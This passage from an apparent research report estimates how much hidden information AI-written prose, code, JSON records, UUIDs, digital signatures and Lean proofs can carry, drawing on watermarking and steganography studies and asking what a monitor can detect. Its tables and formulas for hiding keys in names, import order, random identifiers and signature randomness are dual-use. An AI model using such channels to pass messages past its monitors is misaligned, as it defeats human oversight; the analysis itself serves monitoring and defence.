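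For prose, *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) found 0.57 to 0.62 units of entropy per word in model output, compared with 0.72 in written American English and 1.26 in speech. The models were therefore 14 to 20 per cent below human writing. The absolute values look far too low, since the leaderboard's rate for news implies about 3.6 bits for a six-byte word. Including text generated at higher temperatures also lowered the estimate for the models, when it should have raised it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured 783 bits per 1,274 bytes in model answers, or about 615 bits per 1,000 bytes, close to the leaderboard's figure for news.

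### Grammar and habit

Strict grammar explains only part of code's predictability. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) trained small language models on Java, C, Ruby, Clojure and Haskell, and on English, German and Spanish, with between 12 and 20 million tokens for each language. They left out comments and indentation, so long runs of spaces did not inflate the code's measured predictability.

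Code was still easier to predict. With a model that used only the previous two tokens, a typical Java token took about 3 fewer bits to encode than an English one. With a neural network that could use more of the earlier text, the difference was 4.3 bits. Haskell, a very compact language, was closest to English, with differences of 2.0 and 3.4 bits.

To see how much of the gap between code and English came from grammar, the researchers removed the words and symbols that mainly mark structure, such as keywords, operators and brackets in code, and "the" and "of" in English. For Java with the neural network, the gap grew from 4.3 to 6.6 bits, though it should have shrunk if grammar were the whole explanation. The names and values that programmers choose are harder to predict than brackets, but much easier to predict than English nouns and verbs.

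Another test more strongly suggested that grammar helps make Java more predictable than English. Casalnuovo and colleagues gave a larger neural network the parse tree of each text, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and measured only how well the network predicted the words and symbols that filled the tree. The gap between Java and English fell from 3.4 bits to about 0.9. The tree completely determined 23 per cent of the Java tokens and about 5 per cent of the English ones. But a parse tree also reveals decisions that the programmer made, such as whether to use a loop, so this test may overstate the effect of grammar.

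The remaining difference probably comes from habit. Code is hard to read and mistakes can have serious consequences, so programmers have good reason to stick to familiar patterns. English written under similar pressures is also more predictable than other English. With the neural network, American federal law and cooking recipes were just over one bit per token above Java, while science fiction novels were about four bits above.

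*Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested habit more directly. The lines `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` do the same thing, but most programmers strongly prefer the first. The researchers rewrote Java code without changing its meaning, and checked whether a language model trained on other projects assigned the new version a lower probability. Swapping the terms of a sum or product typically made the affected tokens 0.75 bits harder to predict, meaning the original form was 1.68 times as probable. With a model that also used the recent code, the difference was about 3 bits, or a factor of eight. Adding unnecessary brackets made a difference of only about 0.3 bits.

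The researchers also showed pairs of equivalent lines to 60 people who had passed a short Java test. Participants preferred the line with the higher model probability 62 per cent of the time. Their choices matched the model's probabilities most often for comparisons such as `a < b` and `b > a`, and they were evenly divided about added brackets.

Programmers' habits therefore limit how much information code can hide, even where the grammar allows a free choice. If programmers choose one form eight times as often as its equivalent, the choice can carry only half a bit. The limit can be lower when the monitor can use the style of the rest of the project, although for comparisons in Python, recent code did not strengthen the preference.

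### A study with the opposite result

Febres, Jaffé and Gershenson (2013), in *Complexity measurement of natural and artificial languages*, found higher entropy in code than in prose. They counted how often each word or symbol appeared in 49 pieces of code and 314 English and Spanish texts, mainly speeches and fiction. For a text of L words, D of them different, in which the r-th most common word appears f_r times, they calculated:

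h = −Σ (f_r / L) log_D (f_r / L)

The logarithm uses base D, the size of the text's own vocabulary, instead of base 2. This puts every text on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all its words are equally common. The score measures how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, and a small vocabulary no longer lowers it.

Multiplying h by log₂ D converts it back to bits. According to the curves that Febres and colleagues fitted, a 10,000-word English text has about 1,800 different words and an h of 0.77, while code of the same length has about 620 and an h of 0.78. Code therefore has lower entropy when measured in bits per word, at 7.2 compared with 8.3 for English.

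Even the figures in bits ignore the order of the words. A text that repeats "yes no yes no" has an h of 1, the highest possible, although anyone who has seen its first few words can predict the rest. Code has a lot of this kind of order, because an opened bracket must be closed and a declared variable is usually used later. A language model can use this order to predict what comes next, but word counts don't capture it. Febres and colleagues also removed all comments and joined the words of each on-screen message into a single word, so the code they measured contained almost no prose.

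### Where the uncertainty sits

The figure of 379 bits per 1,000 bytes is an average, and some parts of a Python file may hold more bits than others. *EARL* (2025) examined more than 210,000 tokens that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote in hardware-description code, which specifies a chip's circuits. Most of the syntax was almost completely predictable. The entropy was concentrated in the tokens that determined how the circuit would branch or how its signals would behave. Even the same word, `begin`, had low entropy where the grammar required it and high entropy where the model could have started a different structure.

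In one of the Python problems that Ashkenazi and colleagues used, the task is to check whether two integers have opposite signs. The human-written answer is `return ((x ^ y) < 0)`, which compares the numbers bit by bit. A program could instead multiply them and test whether the product is negative. The programmer has to choose between these methods, but after `x ^` a reader can easily guess the `y`, the comparison with zero and the closing brackets.

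Prose has nearly forced tokens too. *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports that as a model reads more of a text, it predicts a growing share of the next tokens with near certainty. Code and prose differ in degree, and a short piece of code may contain only one or two places where the next token is a real choice.

Comments and documentation raise the total because they are prose. GitHub markdown, at 728 bits per 1,000 bytes, is about as unpredictable as fan fiction and nearly twice as unpredictable as Python. If a 1,000-byte Python file has 300 bytes of comments at the markdown rate and 700 bytes of code at the Python rate, the comments account for 218 of its 484 bits, or 45 per cent. Their real share is probably higher, because the Python rate is an average over whole files, including comments, and so is too high for code alone.

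A comment can also make the code after it easier to predict. Ashkenazi and colleagues left comments out of their entropy scores but let the model read them, because an accurate comment works like a short task description for the next few lines. Some of the uncertainty then moves from the code to the comment.

### Rate and total

A low rate can still add up to a large total. The table compares a short Python function, a paragraph of about 100 words and a code change of more than 1,000 lines. The first total uses the leaderboard's rates for Python and BBC news. The second uses rough rates for models' own output, 0.1 bits per token for code (as in the graphics-chip routines) and 1.6 for prose (as in Mistral's text). It assumes 3.5 bytes per token in code and 4.5 in prose.

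| Output | Length in bytes | Total at leaderboard rates | Total at rough model-output rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short function | 300 | 114 bits | 9 bits |
| Paragraph | 600 | 361 bits | 213 bits |
| Large code change | 50,000 | about 19,000 bits | about 1,400 bits |

At the leaderboard's rates, the paragraph holds three times as much information as the function, and the large change holds about 50 times as much as the paragraph. At the lower rates, the paragraph holds more than twenty times as much as the function, and the large change holds nearly seven times as much as the paragraph.

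Entropy limits the payload, so these totals show roughly what would fit. A 128-bit encryption key is too large for the short function at either set of rates, but it would fit in the paragraph. The code change could hold at least ten such keys.

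## Where a working program has room for hidden bits

Once a programmer has decided what a program does and how, she still has to name its variables, order its statements and choose between equivalent forms. These choices don't change the program's behaviour, so running it can't reveal a message hidden in them. The table lists the main kinds of choice.

| Choice | Example in Python | What narrows it |
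|---|---|---|
| Names | `total`, `order_total` or `amount_due` | the name should describe the value |
| Order of independent statements | which of six imports comes first | many projects sort them |
| Equivalent constructs | `x += 1` or `x = x + 1` | habit |
| Comments | any true remark about the code | it should be worth reading |
| Spacing | blank lines, or where a long line breaks | style guides and automatic formatters |
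| Unused code | a function that nothing calls | reviewers ask why it is there |
| Placement across files | a caching helper in `core` or in `utils` | the layout of the project |

Some of these choices leave the program's behavior unchanged only under certain conditions. `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers, but if `a` and `b` are pieces of text, the two expressions join them in different orders. Swapping two imports is harmless unless loading one library affects the other. A model can always write more comments and unused code, and comments have roughly the entropy of prose. The other choices depend on what the program already contains, so researchers can count them.

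*Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes SrcMarker, a system that hides an identifying number in a function written in C, C++, Java or JavaScript. The paper lists ten kinds of choice, including four naming styles, four ways of adding one to a counter, and `for` or `while` loops. Together these allow 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. Real functions allow fewer on average, because a function without a loop, for example, offers no choice of loop. The average number of combinations ranged from 18 in one set of Java code to just under 100 in a set of C code, so functions of about 45 to 55 lines could hold at most 4.2 to 6.6 bits on average.

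Names seem to offer far more. The same Java code supplied 61,639 legal variable names, so a single free choice among them would hide 15.9 bits. But very few of them would suit a given variable. In one example, SrcMarker renamed a counter from `pos` to `circular`, which is legal but uninformative.

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) counts the choices in whole Python files. It allows two bits for a variable's naming style (such as `num_val` or `NumVal`) and one bit for each place where either of two equivalent forms would work. Solutions to programming contests had room for about 35 bits in files averaging 42 lines, and about 202 bits in files averaging 463 lines. The researchers left out contest files with room for fewer than 32 bits. GPT-4.1's solutions to similar problems had room for about 92 bits in 109 lines.

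### Counting and entropy in one small script

These figures all treat the available options as equally likely. A short Python script that reads a file of orders and prints a total for each month can show how much habit changes the result. The script imports six libraries that don't depend on each other, so the imports can go in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. It also has four variables with eight sensible names each, and three places where either of two idioms would be correct. That makes 720 × 8⁴ × 2³, or about 23.6 million, possible scripts, so the choice of script can carry 24.5 bits if all are equally likely.

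Now suppose that programmers sort their imports 95 per cent of the time, that each variable has one name they choose 70 per cent of the time, and that each idiom has a form they choose 90 per cent of the time. These percentages are invented for the example, although the last is close to the eight-to-one preferences that Casalnuovo and colleagues measured for sums and products in Java. If the favourite has probability p and the n alternatives share the rest equally, the entropy of one choice is:

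H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(n/(1 − p))

For the imports, p is 0.95 and n is 719, so the entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 13.81 = 0.76 bits. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 4.54 = 1.72 bits for one name and 0.47 bits for one idiom.

| Choice | Bits by counting | Favourite chosen | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of six imports | 9.5 | 95% | 0.76 |
| Four names | 12.0 | 70% each | 6.89 |
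| Three idioms | 3.0 | 90% each | 1.41 |
| Whole script | 24.5 | | 9.06 |

The script therefore has room for 24.5 bits if the monitor knows only which forms are correct, and about 9 bits if the monitor also knows how often programmers use each one. The second figure is the maximum for these habits, because the entropy would be lower if some alternatives were more popular than others or if one choice helped to predict the next.

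Habit also changes which parts of the script can hold the most hidden bits. Imports account for 39 per cent of the bits by counting but only 8 per cent of the entropy, while the share from names rises from half to three-quarters. The number of bits also varies a lot from script to script. One script in six uses the most likely option at every choice, and that version carries only 2.6 bits. Hiding a 128-bit key would take at least 15 scripts on average, compared with six by counting.

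### Green-list watermarks

A watermark is a good test of how much hidden information a real program can carry, because the researcher knows what went in, can check what comes out and can run the program to see whether it still works. The best-known kind is the green-list watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model writes each token, the watermarking program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, so the model writes green tokens more often.

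The detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and G of the text's N tokens are green, the detector calculates:

z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. With γ at 0.25, an unmarked text of 60 tokens has about 15 green ones. A text of the same length with 29 green tokens has a z-score of about 4.2, which is strong evidence of a mark.

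The method relies on the model having a choice. Adding 3 to a token's score multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. If a green token and a red one were equally likely before, the green one will now appear 95 per cent of the time, which gives a strong signal and does no harm. But if a red token had a probability of 99 per cent and the only alternative is green, the model will still write the red token 83 per cent of the time, which weakens the mark, and will write the green one 17 per cent of the time, which may break the program. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `import numpy as`, after which the next token is almost certainly `np` and the entropy is only 0.048.

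*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which a watermark broke a program. The best word after `return` was `sum`, but it was on the red list, so the model wrote `mean`, which was on the green list.

SWEET marks only the tokens where the model has several plausible options. At each step it calculates the entropy of the next token and adds δ to the scores of green tokens only if the entropy is above a threshold. The detector calculates the same entropies and ignores every token below the threshold.

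Ignoring the predictable tokens also makes the mark easier to detect. Suppose a 60-token function has 20 open tokens, of which 12 are green, and 40 predictable ones, of which 10 are green by chance. Counting all 60 gives a z-score of 2.1, but counting only the 20 open ones gives 3.6, because the predictable tokens add noise and no signal.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods with StarCoder, an open code-writing model, on three sets of Python problems that come with tests. HumanEval and MBPP contain short general problems, and DS-1000 contains data-science problems. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a marked program above a human-written one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The table gives the share of solutions that passed the tests when each mark was strong enough for an AUROC of at least 0.9.

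| Problems | No mark | Ordinary green-list mark | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

StarCoder is far weaker than current models, so these pass rates are out of date. The comparison still shows that a watermark does much less damage when it is limited to places where the model has several plausible options. Even then, SWEET reduced the number of correct solutions on DS-1000 by more than a quarter.

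A third kind of mark, called distortion-free, is more relevant to secret messages because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and controls only the random draws, as a perfectly hidden message must. Green-list marks change those probabilities, so someone who knows the original probabilities could notice the change. On HumanEval, the distortion-free mark that Lee and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.489, no better than chance. The test ran StarCoder at a temperature of 0.2, which made its already predictable code even more predictable.

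At a temperature of 1.0, the AUROC of this mark rose to 0.733, but only 19.3 per cent of the solutions passed. The extra randomness caused that loss, because only 18.3 per cent of unmarked solutions passed at the same temperature. With a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions, the AUROC stayed at 0.513 even at a temperature of 1.0, although the model wrote whole classes, which are much longer than the HumanEval functions. Lee and colleagues blame the very low entropy of that model's output. The near-chance score suggests that the code had little room for hidden bits, though a result from one method doesn't prove that it had none.

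Much of the room SWEET found for hidden bits was in names. As Lee and colleagues raised the entropy threshold, names grew from 26 to 63 per cent of the marked tokens. Python's reserved words, such as `if` and `for`, grew from 12 to 20 per cent, because they often decide what the program does next, while indentation almost disappeared from the marked tokens.

SWEET's detector has to run the original model, or a closely related one, to find the open tokens. Gu and colleagues replaced that model with a network of 130 million parameters, compared with StarCoder's 15.5 billion. The exact entropy was hard to predict, but the network could predict well enough whether it was above or below a threshold. On HumanEval, the method reached an AUROC of 0.941, and 29.4 per cent of solutions passed. In the same tests, SWEET with the full model averaged 0.944 and 30.1 per cent. A monitor may therefore not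 need a copy of the model to find where a program has room for hidden bits.

### Marks that carry a message

A green-list mark records only that a particular model wrote the code, but other marks carry a payload. SrcMarker puts four bits in each function, using a neural network to choose a variable name and a combination of constructs. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) puts eight bits in a short program while the model writes it. Choi and colleagues put 24 bits in a finished Python file, enough to tell apart 16.8 million models or versions. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (Mohamed, Fathy and colleagues, 2026) puts 64 bits in the layout of a whole project.

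| Mark | Payload | Recovered without edits | After renaming variables | After other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 bits per function | 97% of bits | 63% of bits | 75% of bits after three changes of construct |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 bits per program | 80–89% of bits | 82–84% of bits | 64% of bits after structural rewrites |
| Choi and colleagues | 24 bits per file | 100% of files | 98% of files after 8 renames, 16% after 16 | 30% of files after reordering the terms of sums |
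| Mohamed and colleagues | 64 bits per project | all bits in most runs | all bits | about half the bits after targeted file moves |

Guessing would get half the bits right, so a score of 63 per cent is only slightly better than chance. Choi and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting only the files in which the detector recovered the whole message. Those files averaged 94 lines. SynMark's renaming figures come from the models CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and its figure for structural rewrites comes from OpenCoder.

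A detector can recover much less information than the nominal payload. If errors are random, each bit that the detector reads correctly with probability q provides 1 − H(q) bits of information, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. SynMark's eight-bit payload then provides about 2.3 bits at 80 per cent accuracy, 3.9 at 89 per cent and 0.5 at 64 per cent. SrcMarker's four-bit payload provides 3.3 bits at first and 0.2 after someone renames every variable.

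Even eight bits may be too many to hide in a short program without making it more likely to fail. StarCoder's solutions to HumanEval problems averaged 59 tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the rough rate for a model writing routine code, such a program has about six bits of entropy. An eight-bit mark therefore has to push the model away from the tokens it would otherwise choose, and the pass rates suggest that it does. DeepSeek-Coder solved 34.8 per cent of the problems without a mark, and four earlier eight-bit methods cut this to between 2.4 and 16.5 per cent.

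SynMark kept it at 27.0 per cent, partly because it limits its influence on keywords, operators and spacing, where a change is most likely to break the program. It also resists renaming better than the earlier methods. Those methods use the preceding tokens to decide which part of the message each token carries, so a new variable name makes the detector read the wrong part. SynMark instead uses a learned summary of the code so far, which Xu and colleagues trained to stay the same when the same program is written differently. They tested SynMark against the kinds of edit they had used in training, so unfamiliar edits might do more damage.

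Yang and colleagues' tests also confirm that names have more room for hidden bits than constructs do. The detector read 91 per cent of the bits correctly when SrcMarker used only variable names, and 74 per cent, or about 0.7 bits per function, when it used only constructs. The researchers attribute the lower figure to how few changes of construct each function allows.

Using both lets each back up the other. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the same approach for Python in *MATRIX*. They detected the mark with an average accuracy of 99.2 per cent and broke at most 0.14 per cent of programs. Many short programs have too few suitable places for a mark, but they could still mark two to six times as many programs as earlier methods.

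### What ordinary edits do to a mark

Removing a watermark from prose generally takes a lot of rewording. *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (Suresh, Ugare and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that an editor must change at least half the tokens. Code is easier to change in bulk because a programmer can rename a variable everywhere it appears or add lines that do nothing.

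They tested two marks on Python functions written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama. One was the green-list mark described above, and the other was Unigram, which uses the same green list for the whole text and had been more robust in prose as a result. Single functions of about 100 tokens were too short for reliable detection, and fewer than 30 per cent were detected, so they tested three functions together. They then applied each kind of edit five times.

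| Edit | Green-list mark detected | Unigram mark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Rename a variable | 57% | 20% |
| Insert a print statement | 58% | 32% |
| Insert unused code | 38% | 1% |
| Wrap a statement in an error handler | 22% | 11% |

Unigram's advantage in prose did not carry over to code. This may be because Unigram counts a green variable name every time it appears, so renaming one variable can remove many green tokens.

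Later marks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8 when Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in the marked code. *RoCoMark* (2026) compares four marks, including SWEET and SrcMarker, and finds that all four get weaker as an editor renames more variables.

Hidden messages survive edits better in longer programs because there is more room for repetition. Choi and colleagues assign every available choice in a file to one of the message's bits, take the majority value for each bit, and then use an error-correcting code to fix the remaining errors. After eight renames, they recovered the message from only 1.6 per cent of the 42-line files but from 99.6 per cent of the 463-line ones. Yang and colleagues likewise spread a longer mark over all the functions in a project. They could verify the mark after an attack more often in projects with more functions.

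Repetition didn't help when another language model rewrote the whole program. Choi and colleagues asked five models to refactor marked files without changing their behaviour. The message survived in none of the files that GPT-4.1 rewrote, and in at most 1.6 per cent for three other strong models. It survived in 32.8 per cent of the files that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote, which often left some names or constructs unchanged.

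They also prove that rewriting must remove the mark if the rewriter's output depends only on what the program does. The marked and unmarked versions do the same thing, so the rewriter is equally likely to produce any given result from either one, and the result can't contain any information about the mark. A real model's output also depends on the program's text, so real models meet this condition only approximately. The proof covers only choices that leave behaviour unchanged. If a message affects what the program does, for example how it handles a case that nobody specified, a faithful rewriter will preserve it.

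### Bits in the layout of a project

Mohamed and colleagues avoided most of these edits by leaving the program's text almost unchanged. A large Python project divides its code into files, called modules, and groups them in folders, called packages. A module can often go in any of several packages without affecting what the program does. If it can go in any of eight packages, the choice of package can carry three bits.

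They counted the possible placements in ten projects. In Django, a framework for building websites, 160 modules could each go in any of 32 packages, which gives 5 bits per module, or 800 bits in total. The totals for nine of the projects ranged from 249 to 2,166 bits. The tenth had 63 modules that could carry information but only one package to put them in, so it had no room for hidden bits. A project's layout mattered more than its size. Home Assistant has more than ten times as many modules as Django, but only 239 were usable, because thousands of them share a few dozen file names and the method needs unique names to find its modules again.

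Hiding a 64-bit message in Django required moving about 30 modules and updating references in about 81 files. Django's suite of 16,412 tests then had one new failure, in a test that checked the address of a class that had moved.

The message survived all 216 trials in which the researchers renamed local variables, inserted unused code or print statements, or added error handlers, as expected, because none of these edits moves a module. Moving a random 5 per cent of Django's modules corrupted about one of the 64 bits, and moving a random half corrupted about 16. An attacker can do more damage by working out, without the key, which modules can carry information and moving those. This reduced recovery from Django to chance, but none of the rearranged copies still loaded.

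Renaming files, or the functions and classes that other files use, did similar damage. The detector identifies a module by these names, so changing them interferes with recovering the message. Changing a quarter of the file names was enough to reduce recovery to chance. Nearly all the projects then stopped loading, because the researchers hadn't updated the references. A maintainer who carefully updated them might remove the mark and keep a working program.

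### Why a watermark's payload is a floor

If a detector can recover 24 bits from a file, the file can hold at least 24 bits under the conditions of that test. It may hold many more, because a watermark's designer uses much of the room to make the mark reliable. Choi and colleagues counted room for about 202 bits in their longest files, but these carried the same 24-bit message as the shortest. The rest of the room went to repetition and error correction, which a sender doesn't need if they expect the code to arrive unchanged.

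SrcMarker, the module-placement mark, and Choi and colleagues' mark also use only some of the available choices. All three work on finished code, hide no bits in its comments or the order of its functions, and do not change the algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues describe SoftMark, an earlier mark for compiled programs that used only the order of functions and held 382 to 21,326 bits per program.

The detectors for these marks and for SynMark also don't use the model's probabilities for each token. With those probabilities, schemes such as range coding can use nearly all of the output's entropy.

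But the floor applies only under the test's conditions, and most watermarks don't have to look natural to someone searching for them. In Choi and colleagues' example, the marked code contains the variable `NumVal` and the comparison `0 == NumVal % i`, where most Python programmers would write `num_val` and put the zero last. They count two bits per variable for naming style. If programmers use the usual style 95 per cent of the time and the other three equally often, the entropy is only 0.37 bits per variable. A file with 22 variables then has room for about 8 bits in its naming styles instead of 44.

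Yang and colleagues found that watermarks were harder to hide in code than in prose. They adapted a prose watermark called AWT to code and trained a detector to spot it. The detector had an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 means no missed marks and no false alarms, compared with 0.53 in the original test on prose. The researchers suggest that prose has many small words, such as articles and prepositions, that a writer can change unnoticed, while almost every token in a program matters. However, the scores exaggerate the difference because fewer than 1% of the marked programs still had valid syntax.

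Mohamed and colleagues didn't test whether a reviewer would find their module placements natural, and anyone with an earlier copy of the project could see which modules had moved. Hiding the message in a new project would prevent that comparison, but the placements might still look unnatural. If a programmer would put each of Django's 160 modules in one obvious location 90 per cent of the time, the entropy of the layout would be about 154 bits, compared with the 800 bits found by counting possible layouts.

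## Structured data and formal proofs

Data files usually leave their writer fewer choices than programs do, because the layout is fixed in advance. For example, a delivery company's record might read `{"city": "Leeds", "weight": 2.5, "note": null}` in JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs. The receiving program may reject the record if any bracket, colon, comma or name such as `"city"` is wrong. The layout leaves the values open, but the facts of the delivery determine most of them.

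The frame can still hide some information because its names, or keys, can come in any order. *RFC 8259*, the JSON standard (Bray, 2017), explains that programs exchange data more reliably if they ignore that order. A record with n keys has n! possible orders, so the order can carry log₂(n!) bits. That is 2.6 bits for three keys, 21.8 for ten and 61.1 for twenty.

These figures assume that every order is equally likely, but most programs write the keys in the same order every time. In a file of 100 ten-key records, giving each record its own order could hide about 2,180 bits, but anyone who opened the file would notice the changing order. Using one order throughout could hide only 21.8 bits in the whole file, or none if the documentation specifies the order.

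Optional fields add a little more. A missing note can appear as `null`, as an empty string or not at all, which gives 1.6 bits if the receiver treats all three alike. Equivalent spellings could in theory add much more. The number 100 can also be written as `100.0`, `1e2` or `1E+2`, and any letter in a piece of text can be written as a six-character code, so `"A"` and `"\u0041"` mean the same thing. At one bit per letter, a 200-letter note could hide 200 bits. But software nearly always writes plain letters, so the codes would stand out.

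Surplus digits are harder to spot because they look like data. Each decimal digit can carry log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits. One of Bray's examples marks the precision of two places as "zip", meaning that each position is accurate only to a postal area, but it gives one latitude as 37.371991. Two decimal places locate a point to within about a kilometre, so the last four digits could hold 13.3 bits. A monitor with the same table of postal areas could check every digit, leaving no room for hidden data.

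### Values that are meant to look random

Many records also need an identifier that no other record shares, usually a 128-bit number called a UUID (universally unique identifier). Version 4, defined in the Internet Engineering Task Force standard *RFC 9562*, uses six bits to mark the format and fills the other 122 with random data.

An encrypted message looks random too, so 122 encrypted bits can replace the random ones without changing the distribution. Cachin's extreme case, in which innocent messages are random, is realistic here because every record in the database is supposed to contain random bits.

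The table compares a version-4 UUID with the rest of a ten-key delivery record. The last column assumes that the monitor knows the usual key order and the usual notation for a missing field, and that the scale normally reports four more digits than needed.

| Part of the record | Bits by counting | Bits if the monitor knows the usual format |
|---|---|---|
| Order of ten keys | 21.8 | 0 |
| Three empty fields, each `null` or left out | 3.0 | 0 |
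| Four surplus digits in the weight | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Version-4 UUID | 122 | 122 |

The identifier, a UUID, holds about three-quarters of the capacity for hidden data by counting, and 90 per cent once the monitor accounts for the format. It takes 36 characters to write out, so it holds about 3,390 bits per 1,000 bytes, more than five times the leaderboard's rate for BBC news.

Other versions leave different amounts of room. Version 7 starts with the time in milliseconds and has 74 random bits. The standard doesn't require the clock to be accurate, so a monitor who tolerates an error of up to a second allows about ten more bits. Version 5 is a scrambled form of a name, so it has no free bits if the monitor knows the name and can recompute the identifier. Version 8 leaves 122 bits to the software's developer, and the IETF lists embedding extra information as one possible use. A monitor needs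 the developer's rules to know what a normal version-8 identifier looks like.

Encryption keys and random seeds can also hide information in the same way. A 256-bit key can hold 256 hidden bits. A seed often holds fewer bits than its length suggests, because programmers commonly write 0 or 42.

The figure of 122 bits also holds only if the digits come from a real random-number generator. If a language model makes up the digits itself, some identifiers are more likely than others, so it can hide less information in them. An operator can prevent the model from hiding anything in the identifier by having trusted software fill it in after the model has finished.

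### Subliminal channels in signatures

A digital signature is a random-looking number attached to a message. Trusted software can't simply overwrite it, because only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. In many schemes the signer draws a fresh random number each time, so one message has an enormous number of valid signatures.

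Simmons called hidden messages in this choice subliminal channels, and he calculated their size for two schemes. A signed message of l bits takes up 3l bits on average. Of these, l bits carry the message, another l protect against forgery, and the remaining l can carry a hidden message as long as the visible one. Detecting the hidden message is as hard for an outsider as breaking the signature scheme. J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but that didn't affect the channel in the other, ElGamal.

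If the signer used all the spare bits, the receiver needed her private key to read them and could therefore forge her signature. A signer who kept her key secret could send only a few bits per signature. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, in *The Newton Channel* (1996), estimated this number as about log₂ of the computations she is willing to do, so ten bits take about a thousand tries. The work grows exponentially with the number of bits, as it does in Dedić and colleagues' limit for senders who can only draw samples.

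With only a few hidden bits in the signature on an identity card, a government could record whether the holder has been arrested, has HIV or is politically reliable. Anderson and colleagues also found a compromise for ElGamal that lets a signer send as many hidden bits as the number of key bits she is willing to reveal. The United States' Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) rules out that compromise, but Simmons found in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994) that the DSA still leaves a large channel for hidden data.

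Reducing the randomness closes these channels only if it leaves no choice. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) showed that in a broad class of schemes, a tampered signing program can leak the key over time even with one random bit per signature. It also showed that unique signatures, which have exactly one valid value for each message and public key, resist this attack. A tampered program that always produces valid signatures has to produce the same ones as the honest program, so its signatures carry no extra information.

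A signature scheme that uses no randomness can still accept more than one signature for the same message. EdDSA calculates its "random" number from the message and the private key, so an honest signer always produces the same signature. But the public can't repeat that calculation without the private key, and the check accepts other signatures too. Hartl's *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures* (2018) found that EdDSA therefore still has a subliminal channel, and that none of the known ways to close it is practical. Hartl was most concerned about equipment that signs constantly, such as electricity-grid sensors, because small payloads add up.

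Uniqueness also protects only against programs whose signatures pass the check. A program that misbehaves on one secret message would probably pass every test, and Ateniese and colleagues can prove only a weaker guarantee against such programs. For some schemes with many valid signatures, they propose a trusted filter that replaces each signature with another valid one chosen at random, much as an active warden rewrites a letter. They prove that the filter has to shut down permanently after the first invalid signature, because the pattern of valid and invalid signatures could otherwise carry a message.

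Verifiable random functions, which Hartl notes are closely related to unique signatures, could also make identifiers and seeds safer. Such a function turns an input and a private key into a random-looking number, and anyone with the public key can check that the number is correct. If the monitor chooses the input and fixes the key beforehand, the writer cannot choose the number.

### What a proof checker guarantees

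Formal proofs are like signatures with many valid values, because a theorem nearly always has more than one valid proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small trusted program, confirms that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows, but the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem has other proofs.

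In Lean, each of these lines proves that a + b = b + a for whole numbers: `exact Nat.add_comm a b`, `rw [Nat.add_comm]`, `omega` and `ring`. If all four were equally likely, the choice would carry two bits. The first line names the lemma (an earlier result) that proves the statement. The last two call tactics, programs that search for the proof steps. *What is a Formal Proof?* (2016) notes that users of Coq, Agda and Lean never have to write out a complete proof. They write a script and the software fills in the rest, so different scripts can produce the same complete proof.

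Mathematicians and models also have habits when they write formal proofs. Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour, in *On the Naturalness of Proofs*, tested whether proofs in Coq and HOL Light, two other proof checkers, are repetitive enough for a statistical language model to predict. *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* (2020) reports that they found Coq code highly predictable, and presents a neural network that suggests names for lemmas. A monitor could use such a network to judge whether a name is unusual.

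The choice of lemmas is partly predictable as well. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, scores how unusual a Lean proof's route is. His program finds the 32 earlier theorems with the most similar statements and uses their proofs, along with the wider library, to estimate which results a new proof is likely to use. It then compares this estimate with the results that the proof does use:

S = Σ wᵢ log(1/qᵢ)

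Here qᵢ is the estimated probability of the i-th group of results that the proof uses, and wᵢ is a weight that is larger for rarer groups. Three topologists judged which proof in each of 76 pairs took the less standard route. The score matched the majority's choice on 53 pairs, compared with about 38 expected from guessing. The best language-model judge matched it on 60, but the sample was too small to establish that this judge was better than the score.

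A monitor with access to the library might therefore notice a strange choice of lemma. But Somani's score is weighted, so it isn't a payload in bits, and it leaves out names and the order of steps. The capacity of a proof has to be estimated by reasoning. The table gives an estimate for a short proof with five intermediate steps that don't depend on each other. The percentages are invented, and the last column uses the same formula as the Python script in the previous section.

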